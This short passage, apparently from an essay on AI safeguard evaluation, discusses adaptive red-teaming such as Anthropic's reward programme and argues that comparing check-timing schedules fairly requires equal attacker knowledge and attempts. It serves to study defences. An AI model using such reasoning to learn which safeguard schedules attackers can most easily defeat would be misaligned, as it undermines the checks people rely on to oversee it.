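Anthropic's reward programme comes closer to an adaptive test, because participants could change their approach after each failure. But it tested whole systems, so its results can't be attributed to the timing of the checks. The schedule that works best against a fixed set of prompts may be the easiest for attackers to learn, so a fair comparison would give attackers the same knowledge of the defence and the same number of attempts against every schedule.
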